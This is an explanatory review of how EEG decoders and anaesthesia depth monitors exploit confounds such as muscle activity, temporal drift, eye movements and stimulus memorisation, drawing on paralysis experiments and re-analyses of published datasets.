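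Researchers can break the link by asking participants to keep the jaw equally tense in both conditions, or to clench only in the neutral one. The resting motor units and suppressed smiles described earlier suggest that people don't have good enough control of the face to do this. A neuromuscular block, which paralyses the muscles with a drug, does not depend on that control.

A decoder that relies only on muscle activity will give every paralysed trial the same label, so it will get one class entirely right and the other entirely wrong. Researchers therefore have to report accuracy for each class. They also need some evidence that the brain signal survived, because a paralysed volunteer is on a ventilator and probably uneasy, either of which could also make a decoder fail.

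### Six volunteers in three states

The clearest test of this kind concerns consciousness. Anaesthetists use a neuromuscular block in 62% of general anaesthetics, and by one estimate about one patient in 900 later remembers having been awake. A patient who wakes while paralysed can't signal it, so researchers have proposed hundreds of EEG measures to detect awareness. They usually develop these by comparing awake people with people who are asleep or anaesthetised. The awake people also have more muscle tone, so muscle activity is a confound.

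In *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures*, published in May 2026, Halder, Juel and colleagues separated the two. They used recordings that the Flinders group had made between 2006 and 2008, so the evidence comes from the same small paralysis project as the power measurements described earlier. Ten people had volunteered, but four could not tolerate the insertion of a breathing device, a laryngeal mask, while awake. The other six, aged 40 to 73, rested with their eyes closed in three states:

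- awake, with working muscles;
- awake, but paralysed by cisatracurium;
- sedated with propofol, and still paralysed.

The mask stayed in place throughout. While the volunteers were paralysed and awake, a tight cuff kept the drug out of one arm for up to 18 minutes, so they could still signal with that hand.

Comparing the two awake states shows the effect of muscle activity, since the volunteers were conscious in both. Their muscles were inactive in both paralysed states, so comparing those shows the effect of sedation. A measure of awareness should stay the same between the awake states and change between the paralysed ones.

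Halder and colleagues took two minutes of EEG from each state, cut each recording into 47 overlapping five-second segments and computed each measure at every electrode. They trained a linear classifier on five volunteers and tested it on the sixth. They trained it only on the awake-unparalysed and sedated-paralysed states, the standard comparison in the field. Classifiers were nearly perfect when tested on the same two states if they used gamma power, beta power, the slope of the spectrum from 20 to 40 Hz or Lempel-Ziv complexity.

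Lempel-Ziv complexity measures how hard a signal is to compress. Software records each voltage reading as 1 if it is above a threshold and 0 if it is below, then counts the new patterns that appear along the resulting string. A repetitive string such as 01010101 scores low, while a string of coin tosses scores high because new patterns keep appearing. Fast, irregular muscle activity therefore raises the complexity of an EEG recording.

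The classifiers then had to label the segments from volunteers who were awake but paralysed. With Lempel-Ziv complexity, they called none of these segments "aware", and with gamma power only 1%. With alpha power, they called 93% aware. The average values of two of the measures show why:

| Measure | Awake | Awake, paralysed | Sedated, paralysed | Awake-paralysed segments called aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
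| Lempel-Ziv complexity | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0% |
| Alpha power (logarithm) | −12.27 | −12.20 | −11.63 | 93% |

For complexity, a threshold halfway between the two training states would be about 0.70, and paralysis alone took the awake volunteers below it. About three-quarters of the total fall in complexity came with the paralysis and a quarter with the sedation. For alpha power, the halfway point is −11.95, and the average for the awake, paralysed volunteers stays well on the awake side. The real classifiers used values from every electrode, but the same arithmetic explains their errors.

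In the ordinary test on left-out volunteers, alpha power identified 98% of the awake-unparalysed segments and 93% of the sedated ones, but it scored lower than gamma power and complexity. Anyone who chose a measure by these scores would have rejected alpha power, which later worked, and kept the other two, which failed almost completely.

Other changes during paralysis are unlikely to explain the failures. Below 15 Hz, the volunteers' EEG looked much the same in both awake states, and complexity fell most at the electrodes nearest the large muscles. A new threshold would fix the combined rule in the two-feature example, but it would not have been enough for these classifiers. Halder and colleagues report that errors remained even when they added awake-paralysed data to the training set. Complexity did not differ significantly between the two paralysed states, and the paper is inconsistent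 about the direction of the difference. The averages fall under sedation, but the discussion states that complexity rose in every volunteer.

### How much six people can show

The percentages are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of 0 to 39% for complexity and for gamma power, and 44 to 97% for alpha power. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives an upper limit of 39% for no successes in six attempts, so these intervals treat the six people, rather than the 282 segments, as the sample. That is the right choice, because segments from one person resemble each other.

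The evidence for the failures is much stronger than the evidence for alpha power's success. Complexity differed between the two awake states by 2.1 standard deviations of the individual differences, consistently in all six volunteers. Six people are enough to show that a measure can misclassify a conscious person as unconscious, but too few to show that alpha power would correctly classify nearly all conscious patients.

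It is also uncertain how deeply unconscious the sedated volunteers were. The researchers gave them enough propofol to tolerate the breathing mask, which is deep sedation rather than surgical anaesthesia. The cuff had been released by then, so the volunteers could no longer signal. All six remembered nothing of this period, but propofol impairs memory. If some were partly conscious, the "unaware" label was wrong for them, which would weaken the case for alpha power. But volunteers in the middle state were certainly awake, and most measures still misclassified them.

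Alpha power may also be a shortcut because a classifier could have learned to use it to detect propofol instead of unconsciousness. All the "unaware" recordings came from people on propofol, which often strengthens alpha rhythms at the front of the head. Paralysing volunteers does not separate the drug's effects from those of unconsciousness. Some patients show no alpha rhythm under the anaesthetic gases sevoflurane and desflurane, and the effect of xenon varies between studies. Halder and colleagues advise against generalising the result to other drugs.

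The researchers also searched 55 measures for better candidates. The best two came from a method that separates rhythmic peaks in the spectrum from its smooth background, applied to frequencies from 1 to 20 Hz. Their overall accuracies were 95% and 93%, with lower confidence limits of 74% and 67%. Complexity calculated only in the beta band correctly classified 64% of the awake-paralysed segments, with an interval of 19 to 81%. With so many measures and so few people, some measures will do well by luck, so these results need to be tested on new volunteers and with other drugs.

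### Monitors used in surgery

Hospitals already use devices with the same weakness. The best known calculates the bispectral index (BIS), a number from 0 to 100, from electrodes on the forehead. Fully awake people score in the nineties, and anaesthetists usually aim for 40 to 60 during general anaesthesia. The algorithm is proprietary, but Connor (2022) reconstructed it in *Open Reimplementation of the BIS Algorithms for Depth of Anesthesia*.

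Schuller and Ly (2025), in *Counting the waves*, explain its main steps. One component, called the Beta Ratio, is

log(P₃₀₋₄₇ / P₁₁₋₂₀),

the logarithm of the power between 30 and 47 Hz divided by the power between 11 and 20 Hz. It falls as an anaesthetic takes effect, partly because slower rhythms grow stronger and partly because the muscles relax. In an awake person, muscle supplies more than 90% of the power above 30 Hz. If a paralysing drug removed 90% of the upper band and left the lower one unchanged, the ratio would fall to a tenth of its value, or by 10 decibels, without any change in the brain. The raw ratios span only about 60 decibels.

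The designers of BIS chose the combination of ratios that best matched people's responsiveness in their development data. For the stage between waking and loss of consciousness, manufacturers have typically collected such data without paralysing drugs, so muscle tone and consciousness declined together. BIS is not a neural network, but its designers' choices could build in a shortcut just as training does.

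In 2003, Messner and colleagues paralysed three members of their own team while they were awake. According to *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2*, an essay on an anaesthesia blog, the volunteers' BIS fell from 96 or 97 to minimum values between 9 and 64, then recovered as the paralysis wore off.

Schuller's group repeated the experiment in 2015 with ten volunteers, two paralysing drugs and two newer versions of the monitor. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1* describes how the volunteers, who were anaesthesia providers, answered questions with hand signals, using an arm kept free of the drug. BIS fell as low as 44 on one monitor and 47 on the other, which is within the range for general anaesthesia, and it stayed below 60 for several minutes in some volunteers. It returned to its starting level only after the volunteers could move again. The researchers saw no change in the raw EEG except the loss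 of muscle artifacts and eye movements.

Those two values are extremes. According to the essay, the median during paralysis was 66 after succinylcholine (suxamethonium) and 73 after rocuronium. Such readings suggest sedation rather than anaesthesia, but they would still mislead an anaesthetist about a person who was wide awake.

The group then played the same recordings into other monitors. Schuller, Pretorius and Newbery (2023), in *Response of the GE Entropy™ monitor to neuromuscular block in awake volunteers*, tested one that measures how evenly power is spread across frequencies. Its State Entropy index fell below 60 in eight of nine trials with rocuronium and nine of ten with suxamethonium. Forehead muscle activity is strongest at 20 to 30 Hz, which is within the index's range, although the developers had expected the index to be free of muscle influence because it uses only frequencies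 up to 32 Hz.

Schuller, Pretorius and Newbery (2025), in *Response of the Conox quantitative electroencephalographic monitor to neuromuscular block*, found much the same with a third device. Its index of consciousness fell below 60 in 15 of 19 trials, and 42% of its readings during paralysis were below that level. The replays show that the problem is not limited to BIS, but the results for all three devices come from the same ten volunteers.

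### Objections from clinical practice

*Paralyzed while awake. Part 2* expresses doubt that these monitors depend on muscle as much as the experiments suggest. In Connor's reconstruction, the BIS algorithm does not appear to be designed to use muscle activity. But if it uses frequencies at which muscle supplies most of the power, it is using muscle activity as a shortcut, even if its designers did not intend it to.

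A stronger objection is that BIS monitoring reduced unintended awareness during surgery in at least six clinical trials listed in the essay, all of which allowed paralysing drugs. Two of these trials compared BIS with another form of monitoring, so they lacked an ordinary control group. The monitor may have helped despite its error, because the index reads too low without muscle activity. A high reading in a paralysed patient is therefore still a good reason to check the anaesthetic, but a low reading is poor evidence that the patient is unconscious. This means the monitor can prevent some cases of awareness and miss others.

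BIS must also contain some information from the brain. In *Changes of BIS and AEPex at the return of consciousness*, Kang, Scott and colleagues refer to earlier work in which BIS predicted when fully paralysed patients would regain consciousness. The index evidently combines brain and muscle signals, and the experiments on awake volunteers show what happens when the muscle signal disappears.

We can't tell from records of actual awareness how often the monitors miss it. The Royal College of Anaesthetists' national audit counted 141 reports of certain, probable or possible awareness, and an EEG monitor was in use in six of them (4.3%). Anaesthetists used such monitors in only 2.8% of general anaesthetics, but they chose which cases to monitor. They used them in 23.4% of operations with intravenous anaesthesia and a neuromuscular block, compared with 3.5% of those with anaesthetic gas and a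 block. The auditors also could not confirm that the monitors were running properly throughout.

### Does paralysis itself make people less alert?

A rival explanation, the afferentation theory, is that the index falls because the brain really does become less aroused. Stretch receptors in the muscles normally send signals that stimulate the brain's arousal centres, and paralysis could reduce those signals.

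Jin, Baik and colleagues (2021), in *The influence of neuromuscular blockade on phase lag entropy and bispectral index*, call this theory controversial. Their randomised trial gave rocuronium to 19 patients and saline to 18, just after they had lost consciousness under propofol, with a BIS of about 60. BIS fell over the next four minutes in both groups, with no significant difference between them. At this stage, rocuronium had no clear extra effect, either through muscle loss or through reduced arousal. One likely reason is that muscle activity had already been falling steadily before the injection, so rocuronium had less of it to remove. A trial of this size could also miss a modest difference.

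A further complication is that reversing a neuromuscular block may change the patient's arousal as well as restore muscle tone. *Antagonism of neuromuscular blockade but not muscle relaxation affects depth of anaesthesia* (2005), a randomised trial with 40 patients, found that reversal affected depth of anaesthesia but paralysis itself did not, although the theory predicts both effects.

The awake volunteers may have been a little less alert, but that can't justify the monitors' readings. The volunteers were answering questions by hand while the monitors gave values typical of sedation or anaesthesia.

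### What anaesthetists are told to do

*Monitoring the brain: numbers or waves?*, a 2026 newsletter article from the European Society of Anaesthesiology and Intensive Care (ESAIC), cites current guidelines that recommend EEG monitoring when a patient receives intravenous anaesthesia and a neuromuscular block. There is a sound reason to monitor these patients, since they can't move to show that the dose is too low, but this is also the situation where the shortcut matters. The article also announces a debate about whether anaesthetists should rely on the monitor's index or learn to read the raw EEG, and cites British guidelines that recommend watching both.

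Schuller and Ly would keep the monitors as an alarm. They advise anaesthetists to use established doses with a safety margin, to check the equipment and the raw EEG if the index behaves unexpectedly, and not to lower the dose because the index is low. This advice allows for the fact that the index can read too low in a paralysed patient who is awake, as long as nobody takes the absence of an alarm as proof that the patient is unconscious.

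### Decoding attempted movement

Paralysis can also provide evidence in favour of a decoder, because a decoder that still works when the muscles cannot must be using something other than muscle activity.

Blokland, Spyrou and colleagues (2015), in *Detection of attempted movement from the EEG during neuromuscular block*, tried this with four healthy volunteers. They hoped to detect awareness during surgery from a patient's attempts to move. The volunteers first moved their right hand repeatedly in response to a sound. The researchers then put a tourniquet on the arm, injected rocuronium below it and asked the volunteers to keep trying. Electrical activity in the paralysed muscles was 0.2% to 3.0% of its level during real movement.

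A logistic regression distinguished attempts from rest with 81% accuracy (chance was 50%), and individual scores ranged from 73% to 92%. When the researchers trained the classifier on real movements made before the injection and tested it on attempts made afterwards, accuracy was still 79%. This second test is out-of-distribution because the hand moved in the training data but not in the test data. A classifier that relied on the movement itself, or on sensations from the moving hand, should have failed.

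But the drug paralysed only one forearm, whose muscles are too far from the scalp to contribute much to EEG. The volunteers could still move their face, jaw and neck, so the experiment did not test the most worrying shortcut, which is muscle activity in those areas. Three of the four volunteers found the task difficult, and a person straining to move a paralysed hand may well clench their teeth.

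Other details give good reason to think that a brain signal contributed, although they come from the signal's pattern and not from the paralysis. The classifier used only frequencies from 8 to 24 Hz, where muscle activity is less dominant. Power over the left sensorimotor cortex fell during the attempts and rose again afterwards, as it does when people really move their right hand. Blokland and colleagues also applied a Laplacian filter, which suppresses widespread signals by subtracting the activity at surrounding electrodes from the activity at each electrode.

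Using the method in surgery would require another step, since these volunteers were fully awake and moved on cue. In a later experiment, described in *Median Nerve Stimulation Based BCI*, Blokland's group gave increasing doses of propofol to people who were moving in time with beeps, but a patient who wakes unexpectedly would have no such cue.

### Patients with a paralysed hand

People with lasting paralysis can provide far more data than volunteers who can tolerate being paralysed for only a few minutes. *On the design of EEG-based movement decoders for completely paralyzed stroke patients* (Spüler, López-Larraz and Ramos-Murguialday, 2018) analysed four weeks of daily sessions from 37 people who could not actively extend the fingers of one hand. In each trial, the patients tried to move the paralysed arm or hand while a robotic device moved it. The researchers compared decoders trained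 on EEG with decoders trained on signals from eight pairs of muscle electrodes, four on each arm.

EEG gave significantly better results than muscle activity, so residual activity in the arms can't explain the whole EEG result. Muscle activity did better in only seven of the 37 patients. Five of those seven had milder impairments, so they probably had more muscle activity left to decode. By contrast, McDermott and colleagues found that muscle electrodes gave better results than EEG in stroke patients who could still make the movements.

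The scores were modest, though. The best EEG decoder typically detected movement about 60% of the time when patients were trying to move and 40% of the time when they were resting, which gives a balanced accuracy of 60%. The decoder had to make a new decision every 40 milliseconds, which is harder than labelling a whole trial, but a signal this weak could easily come partly from muscles.

Spüler and colleagues found that a decoder could detect patients' attempts to move the paralysed arm partly from muscle activity in the healthy arm, which the patients tensed involuntarily. The patients may also have tensed their faces and necks, where the researchers had placed no muscle electrodes. The researchers did not remove artifacts because they wanted the analysis to resemble live use.

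The comparison of filters raises the same suspicion. Average referencing, which can spread a strong artifact to every channel, gave significantly higher accuracy than a Laplacian filter. Spüler and colleagues warn that the classifier may have learned head, eye or muscle activity that accompanied the patients' attempts to move. They recommend the Laplacian filter for treatment despite its lower accuracy, because the aim is to reward brain activity and not just to detect an attempt.

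A stricter test would use people who can't move their faces either. Blokland and colleagues cite earlier work that detected attempted movement in people with tetraplegia and people in a locked-in state. But people with tetraplegia can usually still clench their jaws, and many locked-in people can move their eyes. Researchers would have to record any muscles that remain active and check that their activity does not predict the label.

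Even if a decoder works for people with no usable muscle activity, that doesn't show what the same software learns from able-bodied people. Emotiv's claim about locked-in users has this limitation. To find out, researchers would have to train the decoder on able-bodied people and apply it unchanged to people who can't move. Failure would be ambiguous, because illness or injury may have altered the brain signal too. Temporarily paralysing the head muscles avoids this problem, since the same person can provide both the training data and the test data, but few volunteers will agree to it.

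## Re-analyses of published datasets: timing, eye movements and repeated stimuli

Even when muscle activity has been ruled out, a high score may have explanations other than the brain signal. The label may also correlate with when the trial took place, where the participant was looking, or which picture or video was on the screen. Researchers have found most of these confounds by re-analysing published datasets. They relabel the trials, split them differently, or replace the EEG with data that contain no brain signal.

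### How the time of a trial can reveal its label

An EEG recording changes slowly even when the person does nothing. Skin potentials drift, and brain rhythms grow stronger and weaker over minutes. Segments recorded close together therefore resemble each other more than segments recorded far apart. This becomes a confound in a block design, which presents all trials of one class together. If the test trials come from the same blocks as the training trials, a decoder can classify them just by recognising the block.

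Suppose the average voltage at an electrode differs between two blocks by half the standard deviation of the noise in a single trial. One electrode then tells the blocks apart with an accuracy of Φ(0.25), or 59.9%. With n electrodes whose noise is independent, the accuracy is

Φ(0.25·√n),

which reaches 99.4% at n = 100. Neighbouring electrodes share much of their noise, so the real gain is smaller. Still, a drift that nobody would notice in a single trace can identify a block almost perfectly across a whole cap.

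### The dispute over 40 classes of pictures

In 2017, Spampinato, Palazzo and colleagues reported that a neural network could classify which of 40 types of object a person was looking at from half a second of EEG, with 82.9% accuracy against a chance level of 2.5%. Six people each viewed 40 blocks of 50 photographs, with one class per block and a 10-second blank screen after each block. Every block supplied both training and test trials.

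Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018) re-analysed the released data in *Training on the test set?* and found that the network still reached 92.9% accuracy when the half second of EEG was replaced by a single reading from each electrode, taken at a random moment while the picture was on the screen. A decoder that relied on how the brain's response to a picture changes over time should have lost most of its accuracy.

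They then recorded a new participant who saw the same pictures twice, once in blocks and once in random order. The table gives results for a support vector machine, which separates classes by the widest possible margin, on unfiltered data, and for a convolutional network on data filtered to 14–71 Hz:

| Order of pictures | Labels | Support vector machine, unfiltered | Convolutional network, filtered |
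|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | true classes | 100.0% | 60.5% |
| Random | true classes | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Random | one arbitrary label per block | 100.0% | 47.7% |

In the last row, the researchers gave all 50 pictures in a block the same label, although the pictures came from many classes. Both classifiers learned these labels, even though they matched only the time when the pictures were shown. When the labels matched the pictures but not the time, both classifiers performed at chance.

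Li and colleagues also removed the slow frequencies from the original data, and the original network's accuracy fell from about 93% to about 30%. This suggests that slow drift accounted for most of the score, but 30% is still far above chance. When they trained on five people and tested on the sixth, accuracy was at chance. That result is harder to interpret, because people's brain responses to pictures also differ.

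The 2017 paper also claimed to have used brain signals to guide an image classifier. Its researchers had trained an image-recognition network to reproduce the codes that their EEG network assigned to pictures. Li and colleagues replaced the EEG codes with random ones, drawing 128 numbers for each class and adding noise to imitate different people and pictures. A classifier built on these codes sorted photographs from 30 other classes with 95.9% accuracy, compared with 94.9% for one that used the image network's own output. The procedure therefore works with any codes that are similar within a class and different between classes, so its success is not evidence that brain signals contributed.

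### The reply and what it leaves unexplained

In *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification*, Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2020) conceded that they had used unfiltered data and that slow drift had inflated their result. With filtered data, their best network reached 31.3% accuracy at 5–95 Hz and 48.8% at 55–95 Hz. They argued that drift could hardly explain the higher figure, because waves this fast stay correlated with themselves only briefly.

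That is true of the waves, but their strength, which a network can easily detect, can change over minutes. The band from 55 to 95 Hz is also where muscle activity far exceeded brain activity in the paralysis recordings of Pope and colleagues. If a viewer's forehead or jaw slowly tenses or relaxes during a session, the level of muscle activity will differ from block to block. A block design can therefore make muscle tone a confound even if the pictures have no effect on the face.

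Their better argument is that a network that recognises when the EEG was recorded should label the EEG from a blank screen as the class just before or just after it. The networks did so for 3.8% to 9.1% of the segments, where chance was 5%. This is evidence against a large effect of timing. However, a black screen after 25 seconds of rapidly changing photographs probably also alters brain rhythms and eye movements, so a network that relied on timing might still fail to label the blank-screen EEG as a neighbouring class.

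Palazzo and colleagues also repeated the random-order experiment with six people, who each saw 1,000 pictures. When they gave each block one arbitrary label, accuracy was at most 15.8% with a single decoder for all six people and 19.6% with a separate decoder for each person, far below the 47.7% that Li and colleagues had found. They took chance to be 2.5%, but 1,000 pictures in blocks of 50 make 20 labels, so chance is 5%. They attributed the difference in accuracy to Li and colleagues' sessions, which lasted more than 23 minutes without a reported break, and to Li and colleagues' use of a separate decoder for each person. Long, dull sessions could well make people inattentive and increase drift.

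However, their new recordings took place in a single session, while the original experiment divided its 40 classes among four sessions. A network that recognised only the session could raise its accuracy from 2.5% to 10% by guessing among that session's ten classes. The new recordings lack this cue, so they may understate how much timing contributed to the original score.

Their own networks also performed at chance when the pictures came in random order with their true labels. Palazzo and colleagues suggest that rapid switching between classes weakens the brain's response. If so, the evidence that these networks can decode pictures comes only from a design in which each person saw each class in one block, where the effect of the picture can't be separated from the effect of time.

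### Watermelons

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Beware of Overestimated Decoding Performance Arising from Temporal Autocorrelations in Electroencephalogram Signals*, removed the brain altogether. They put 64-electrode caps on ten watermelons and recorded each for more than an hour. They then cut up and labelled the recordings as if the watermelons had taken part in three well-known experiments, on pictures, emotions and the direction of attention. For comparison, they did the same with EEG from ten people who had in fact been listening to speech:

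| Imitated experiment | Chance | Watermelons | People | Watermelons, whole segments held out | People, whole segments held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 picture classes | 2.5% | 88.8% | 69.8% | – | – |
| 4 emotion classes | 25% | 88.7% | 74.4% | 24.7% | 25.3% |
| 2 directions of attention | 50% | 82.7% | 93.3% | 50.0% | 59.3% |

In the middle two columns of results, the researchers assigned short samples to training and testing at random. In the last two, they kept each continuous single-label segment entirely in either training or testing, and accuracy fell to chance or near it. The 59.3% has a standard error of about 4 points. They could not apply this control to the picture experiment because each class had only one segment. A generative model trained on the watermelon data produced recognisable images of what the watermelons were labelled as having seen.

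An EEG recording from a watermelon contains drift from the electrodes and equipment but no muscle or brain activity. Drift alone is therefore enough for a high score, although a decoder trained on people watching pictures may also have used something else. Filtering doesn't reliably fix this, since Xu and colleagues got high accuracy in every frequency band they tried. In people at rest, the strength of alpha, mu and beta rhythms stays correlated for several hundred seconds, and filtering out those rhythms would also remove the brain signals that most decoders need.

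### Timing in speech, handwriting and diagnosis

The speech dataset "Thinking out loud" has the same flaw. Adeika and Osuagwu tabulated the position of every trial and found the same order in all 30 sessions: 40 trials of words spoken aloud, then 80 of inner speech, then 80 in which participants visualised the word's meaning. A rule based only on a trial's position separates the inner speech trials from the visualised ones perfectly. Before they noticed this, their decoder had separated the two with 86.0% accuracy, which could easily have been mistaken for a discovery about inner speech.

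They tried to make the comparison valid by using only the last trials of one block and the first trials of the next, which are close together in time. But the recording also stopped and restarted between blocks. To measure the effect of such a break, they tested how well trials before a break could be told apart from trials after it when the condition stayed the same. Accuracy ranged from 50.3% to 63.3%. After they allowed for this effect, inner and visualised speech differed reliably at only one of the four window sizes. Speech aloud remained distinguishable at all four, as expected given how much muscle activity it produces.

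Re-analysts can also misread a dataset. The file codes speech aloud as 0, but Adeika and Osuagwu mistook this code for inner speech for months, so the 34.2% accuracy they reported for inner speech came from people talking aloud.

A decoder's errors can reveal a timing shortcut when the raw order of trials isn't available. Ravishankar, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models*, looked at the errors in a study of imagined handwriting with a block design. The decoder tended to confuse neighbouring letters of the alphabet, such as f and g, whereas a decoder of hand movements should mostly confuse letters with similar strokes. If participants worked through the alphabet in order, neighbouring letters were also close in time, which would explain the pattern.

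Medical EEG has an extreme form of the block design. A person's diagnosis stays the same throughout a recording, so each recording is a single block. The leakage that Brookshire and colleagues described between segments of one person's recording is therefore closely related to the problem with the watermelons. Xu and colleagues cite their work on epilepsy detection as another case of this problem, since in both cases the researcher splits a continuous recording with one label between training and testing.

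Keeping all of a person's segments in either the training set or the test set prevents a decoder from using the person's identity as a shortcut, but it is less reliable against timing shortcuts. "Thinking out loud" used the same order of conditions in every session, so a decoder could learn to associate visualised speech with signs of fatigue and apply that rule to someone new. Randomising the order within each session would prevent this, but it can't help when the label is a diagnosis, which stays the same throughout a session.

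### Eye movements in handwriting studies

Eye movements produce voltages that electrodes at the front of the head pick up easily, and people tend to look at what they are writing. Ravishankar and colleagues examined several published handwriting studies for this confound. In one of the earliest, Pei and Ouyang (2021) had participants write the characters of "HELLO, WORLD!" on a tablet, each in its own box, and reported 94% accuracy in a ten-way classification.

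Ravishankar and colleagues used the independent component that followed horizontal eye movement as a decoder's only input, and the decoder scored 85.6%. Each character had a fixed position, so the direction of gaze was almost enough to identify the character.

Both words of the phrase contain the letter L, which allowed an out-of-distribution test. The researchers trained a decoder on the Ls from the first word, along with all the other letters, and tested it on the L from the second. The hand makes the same strokes in both places, but the decoder did no better than chance. It had learned where the participant was writing instead of which letter they were writing. The arm also moves across the tablet, so this test alone can't show that the signal came from the eyes, but the score from the eye component makes them the most likely source.

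Another dataset, in which people traced all 26 letters with a finger, had a reported decoding accuracy of about 45%. Ravishankar and colleagues trained a decoder on only five of its electrodes, two on the forehead and three on the right side of the head, where eye and shoulder movements often contaminate the signal. Accuracy was about 24%, compared with a chance level of 3.8%. This is weaker evidence for artifacts than the eye component, because those electrodes also record some brain activity. The letter appeared on the screen when the participant had to start tracing, so part of the 24% could come from the brain's response to seeing it. That response wouldn't help a decoder identify a letter that someone wants to write but can't see on a screen.

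In a third study, participants saw their strokes appear on the screen as they traced letters, and a decoder identified the letter with 31% accuracy across all 26. The participants probably followed the moving line with their eyes. The original researchers found that gamma activity at the front of the head contributed most to the decoding, whereas the brain signal for hand movement should be strongest near the midline.

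To test how well decoding works without these confounds, Ravishankar and colleagues collected their own data from four people. The participants wrote L, V, O or W on a tablet without looking at it, kept their eyes on a cross on the monitor, and received the letters in mixed order. The screen went blank between the letter and the signal to write. The best decoder identified 41.3% of the letters when given the exact time the writing began and 32.4% without it, compared with 25% by chance. For imagined writing the figure was 28.8%, and a decoder trained on some sessions performed at chance on others. The participants moved their hands and arms in the first two tests, so some movement artifact may remain in those scores despite cleaning. Imagined writing avoids that problem, but its score was only about 4 points above chance.

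### Recognising the stimulus instead of its category

A steady gaze and random order don't help if the same picture appears in both the training and the test data. The brain responds differently to each photograph, and a decoder can learn that response together with the photograph's label. Because this signal comes from the brain, cleaning the data would not and should not remove it. But a decoder that does this has learned to recognise individual pictures, for example 12 pictures of fruit and vegetables, and may fail on a thirteenth.

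Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind (2024), in *Learning Exemplar Representations in Single-Trial EEG Category Decoding*, tested whether decoders can learn to recognise individual pictures. They used a dataset in which ten people had seen 72 pictures from six categories, each picture 72 times in random order. They regrouped the pictures into 12 pseudocategories, each with one picture from every original category: one human face, one animal body, one fruit or vegetable and so on. The pictures in a pseudocategory share nothing that distinguishes them from the other pictures, so a decoder can beat chance only by recognising individual pictures.

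All six types of decoder beat the chance level of 8.3%. The best, a deep convolutional network, reached 16.7%. In a second dataset, with 23 pictures in each of five pseudocategories, the best score was 30.6% against a chance level of 20%, so using more pictures doesn't remove the problem. Kilgallen and colleagues count 12 later studies that used the first dataset to decode categories, none of which mentions the risk. They did not rerun those studies' models, so it is unknown how much the published scores are inflated.

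### Emotion labels that belong to the video

In emotion research, the shortcut can survive even a test on new people. Xu and Plataniotis (2026), in *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?*, examined two widely used datasets, SEED and FACED, in which participants watched short videos. The designers assigned each video an emotion in advance. If z is the video and y the label, then

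y = π(z),

where π is a fixed list that gives the emotion for each video. A decoder that recognises the video therefore gets the label for free, whatever the viewer feels. Leave-one-subject-out testing does not break this link, because the new person watches the same videos with the same labels. Viewers may share brain responses to a video's cuts and sounds, and perhaps a smile at the same joke.

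Xu and Plataniotis tested the published models CLISA, MSHCL and DAEST. Each has an encoder, which turns EEG into a compact description, and a classifier, which assigns the emotion. Developers train the encoder to give similar descriptions to different people watching the same video, which seems likely to teach it to recognise videos. The study did not test whether this training causes the models to recognise videos.

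The first diagnostic is a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the video from the encoder's output. The probe can do better than chance even if the output reflects only the emotion, because the emotion narrows down the possible videos. Xu and Plataniotis therefore calculated the best possible score from the emotion alone.

For the second diagnostic, they adapted the pseudocategories of Kilgallen and colleagues, grouping videos so that each group contained one from every emotion. They compared accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar videos, always testing on people left out of training. For the third, they measured how much the emotion score itself drops when the videos are unfamiliar. They retrained the classifier on a reduced set of videos and compared its accuracy on new people watching those videos with its accuracy on new people watching other videos.

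| | FACED, 2 classes | FACED, 9 classes | SEED, 3 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy in naming the video | 27.0–58.5% | 25.5–55.3% | 40.3–43.9% |
| Chance for the probe | 4.2% | 3.6% | 6.7% |
| Best probe score from emotion alone | 8.3% | 33.3% | 20.0% |
| Pseudocategory advantage of familiar videos | 19.0–24.5 points | 6.0–21.6 points | 38.8–46.6 points |
| Loss of emotion accuracy on new videos, corrected | 5.4–26.1 points | 2.2–44.4 points | 12.1–12.2 points |

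The SEED column covers only two models, because Xu and Plataniotis could not reproduce MSHCL's published accuracy there.

The losses in the last row are corrected for inflated test scores. On the two-class task, DAEST's accuracy fell from 81.8% on familiar videos to 61.0% on new ones, a loss of 20.8 points. With shuffled training labels, the same procedure gave an accuracy 5.4 points higher on new videos than on familiar ones. The procedure selects each model's best training stage using the test data, which inflates the score more when the test set is small, as it is for new videos. Correcting for this raises the loss to 26.1 points. The correction assumes that the inflation is the same with real labels as with shuffled ones, which is plausible but not certain.

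The 44.4-point loss, also from DAEST, calls for more caution. In the nine-class task, each test on new videos covered only the three emotions from which the researchers had removed training videos, so some of the loss may reflect a shortage of examples of those emotions. However, the encoders had already seen all the videos during their own training, which makes the losses too small.

MSHCL lost only 2.4 points on the two-class task before correction and still scored 74.0% on new videos, so the models differ greatly in how much they depend on the shortcut. That score doesn't show that the remaining signal came from the brain, since people may smile at an unfamiliar funny video too.

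### Decoders that work without EEG

Some systems can do well without any information from the participant. Several groups have trained models to turn EEG into text while people read sentences. These combine an EEG encoder with a language model that has already learned from large amounts of text. Jo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Are EEG-to-Text Models Working?*, replaced the EEG features with random numbers during training, testing or both. The scores below are for a system based on the language model BART. They are BLEU-1 scores, which roughly measure the percentage of words in the output that also occur in the correct sentence:

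| Training input | Test input | With correct previous words | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| EEG | EEG | 39.3 | 13.7 |
| EEG | noise | 39.3 | 13.9 |
| noise | EEG | 39.7 | 14.1 |
| noise | noise | 39.7 | 14.2 |

The third column shows the effect of teacher forcing, in which the evaluation gives the model the correct previous words at each step, regardless of what the model produced. A language model can often predict the next word from those, so the score nearly triples. When someone uses the system to communicate, the correct words aren't available, because the system is supposed to decode them.

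Without that help, the system trained and tested on EEG produced a sentence about a man's election to the US House of Representatives in 1946 from the EEG of someone reading a lukewarm film review. Its score came from common words and from the kind of text it had seen in training. Unlike a muscle shortcut, this one doesn't need a confound in the recording.

With another language model, T5, replacing EEG with noise at test time lowered the score without teacher forcing from 16.6 to 15.4 on one set of texts and from 16.8 to 15.7 on another. EEG may have contributed to the higher scores, but the results have no margins of error. A model trained and tested on noise scored 15.5 and 16.3, so any contribution from EEG would be slight.

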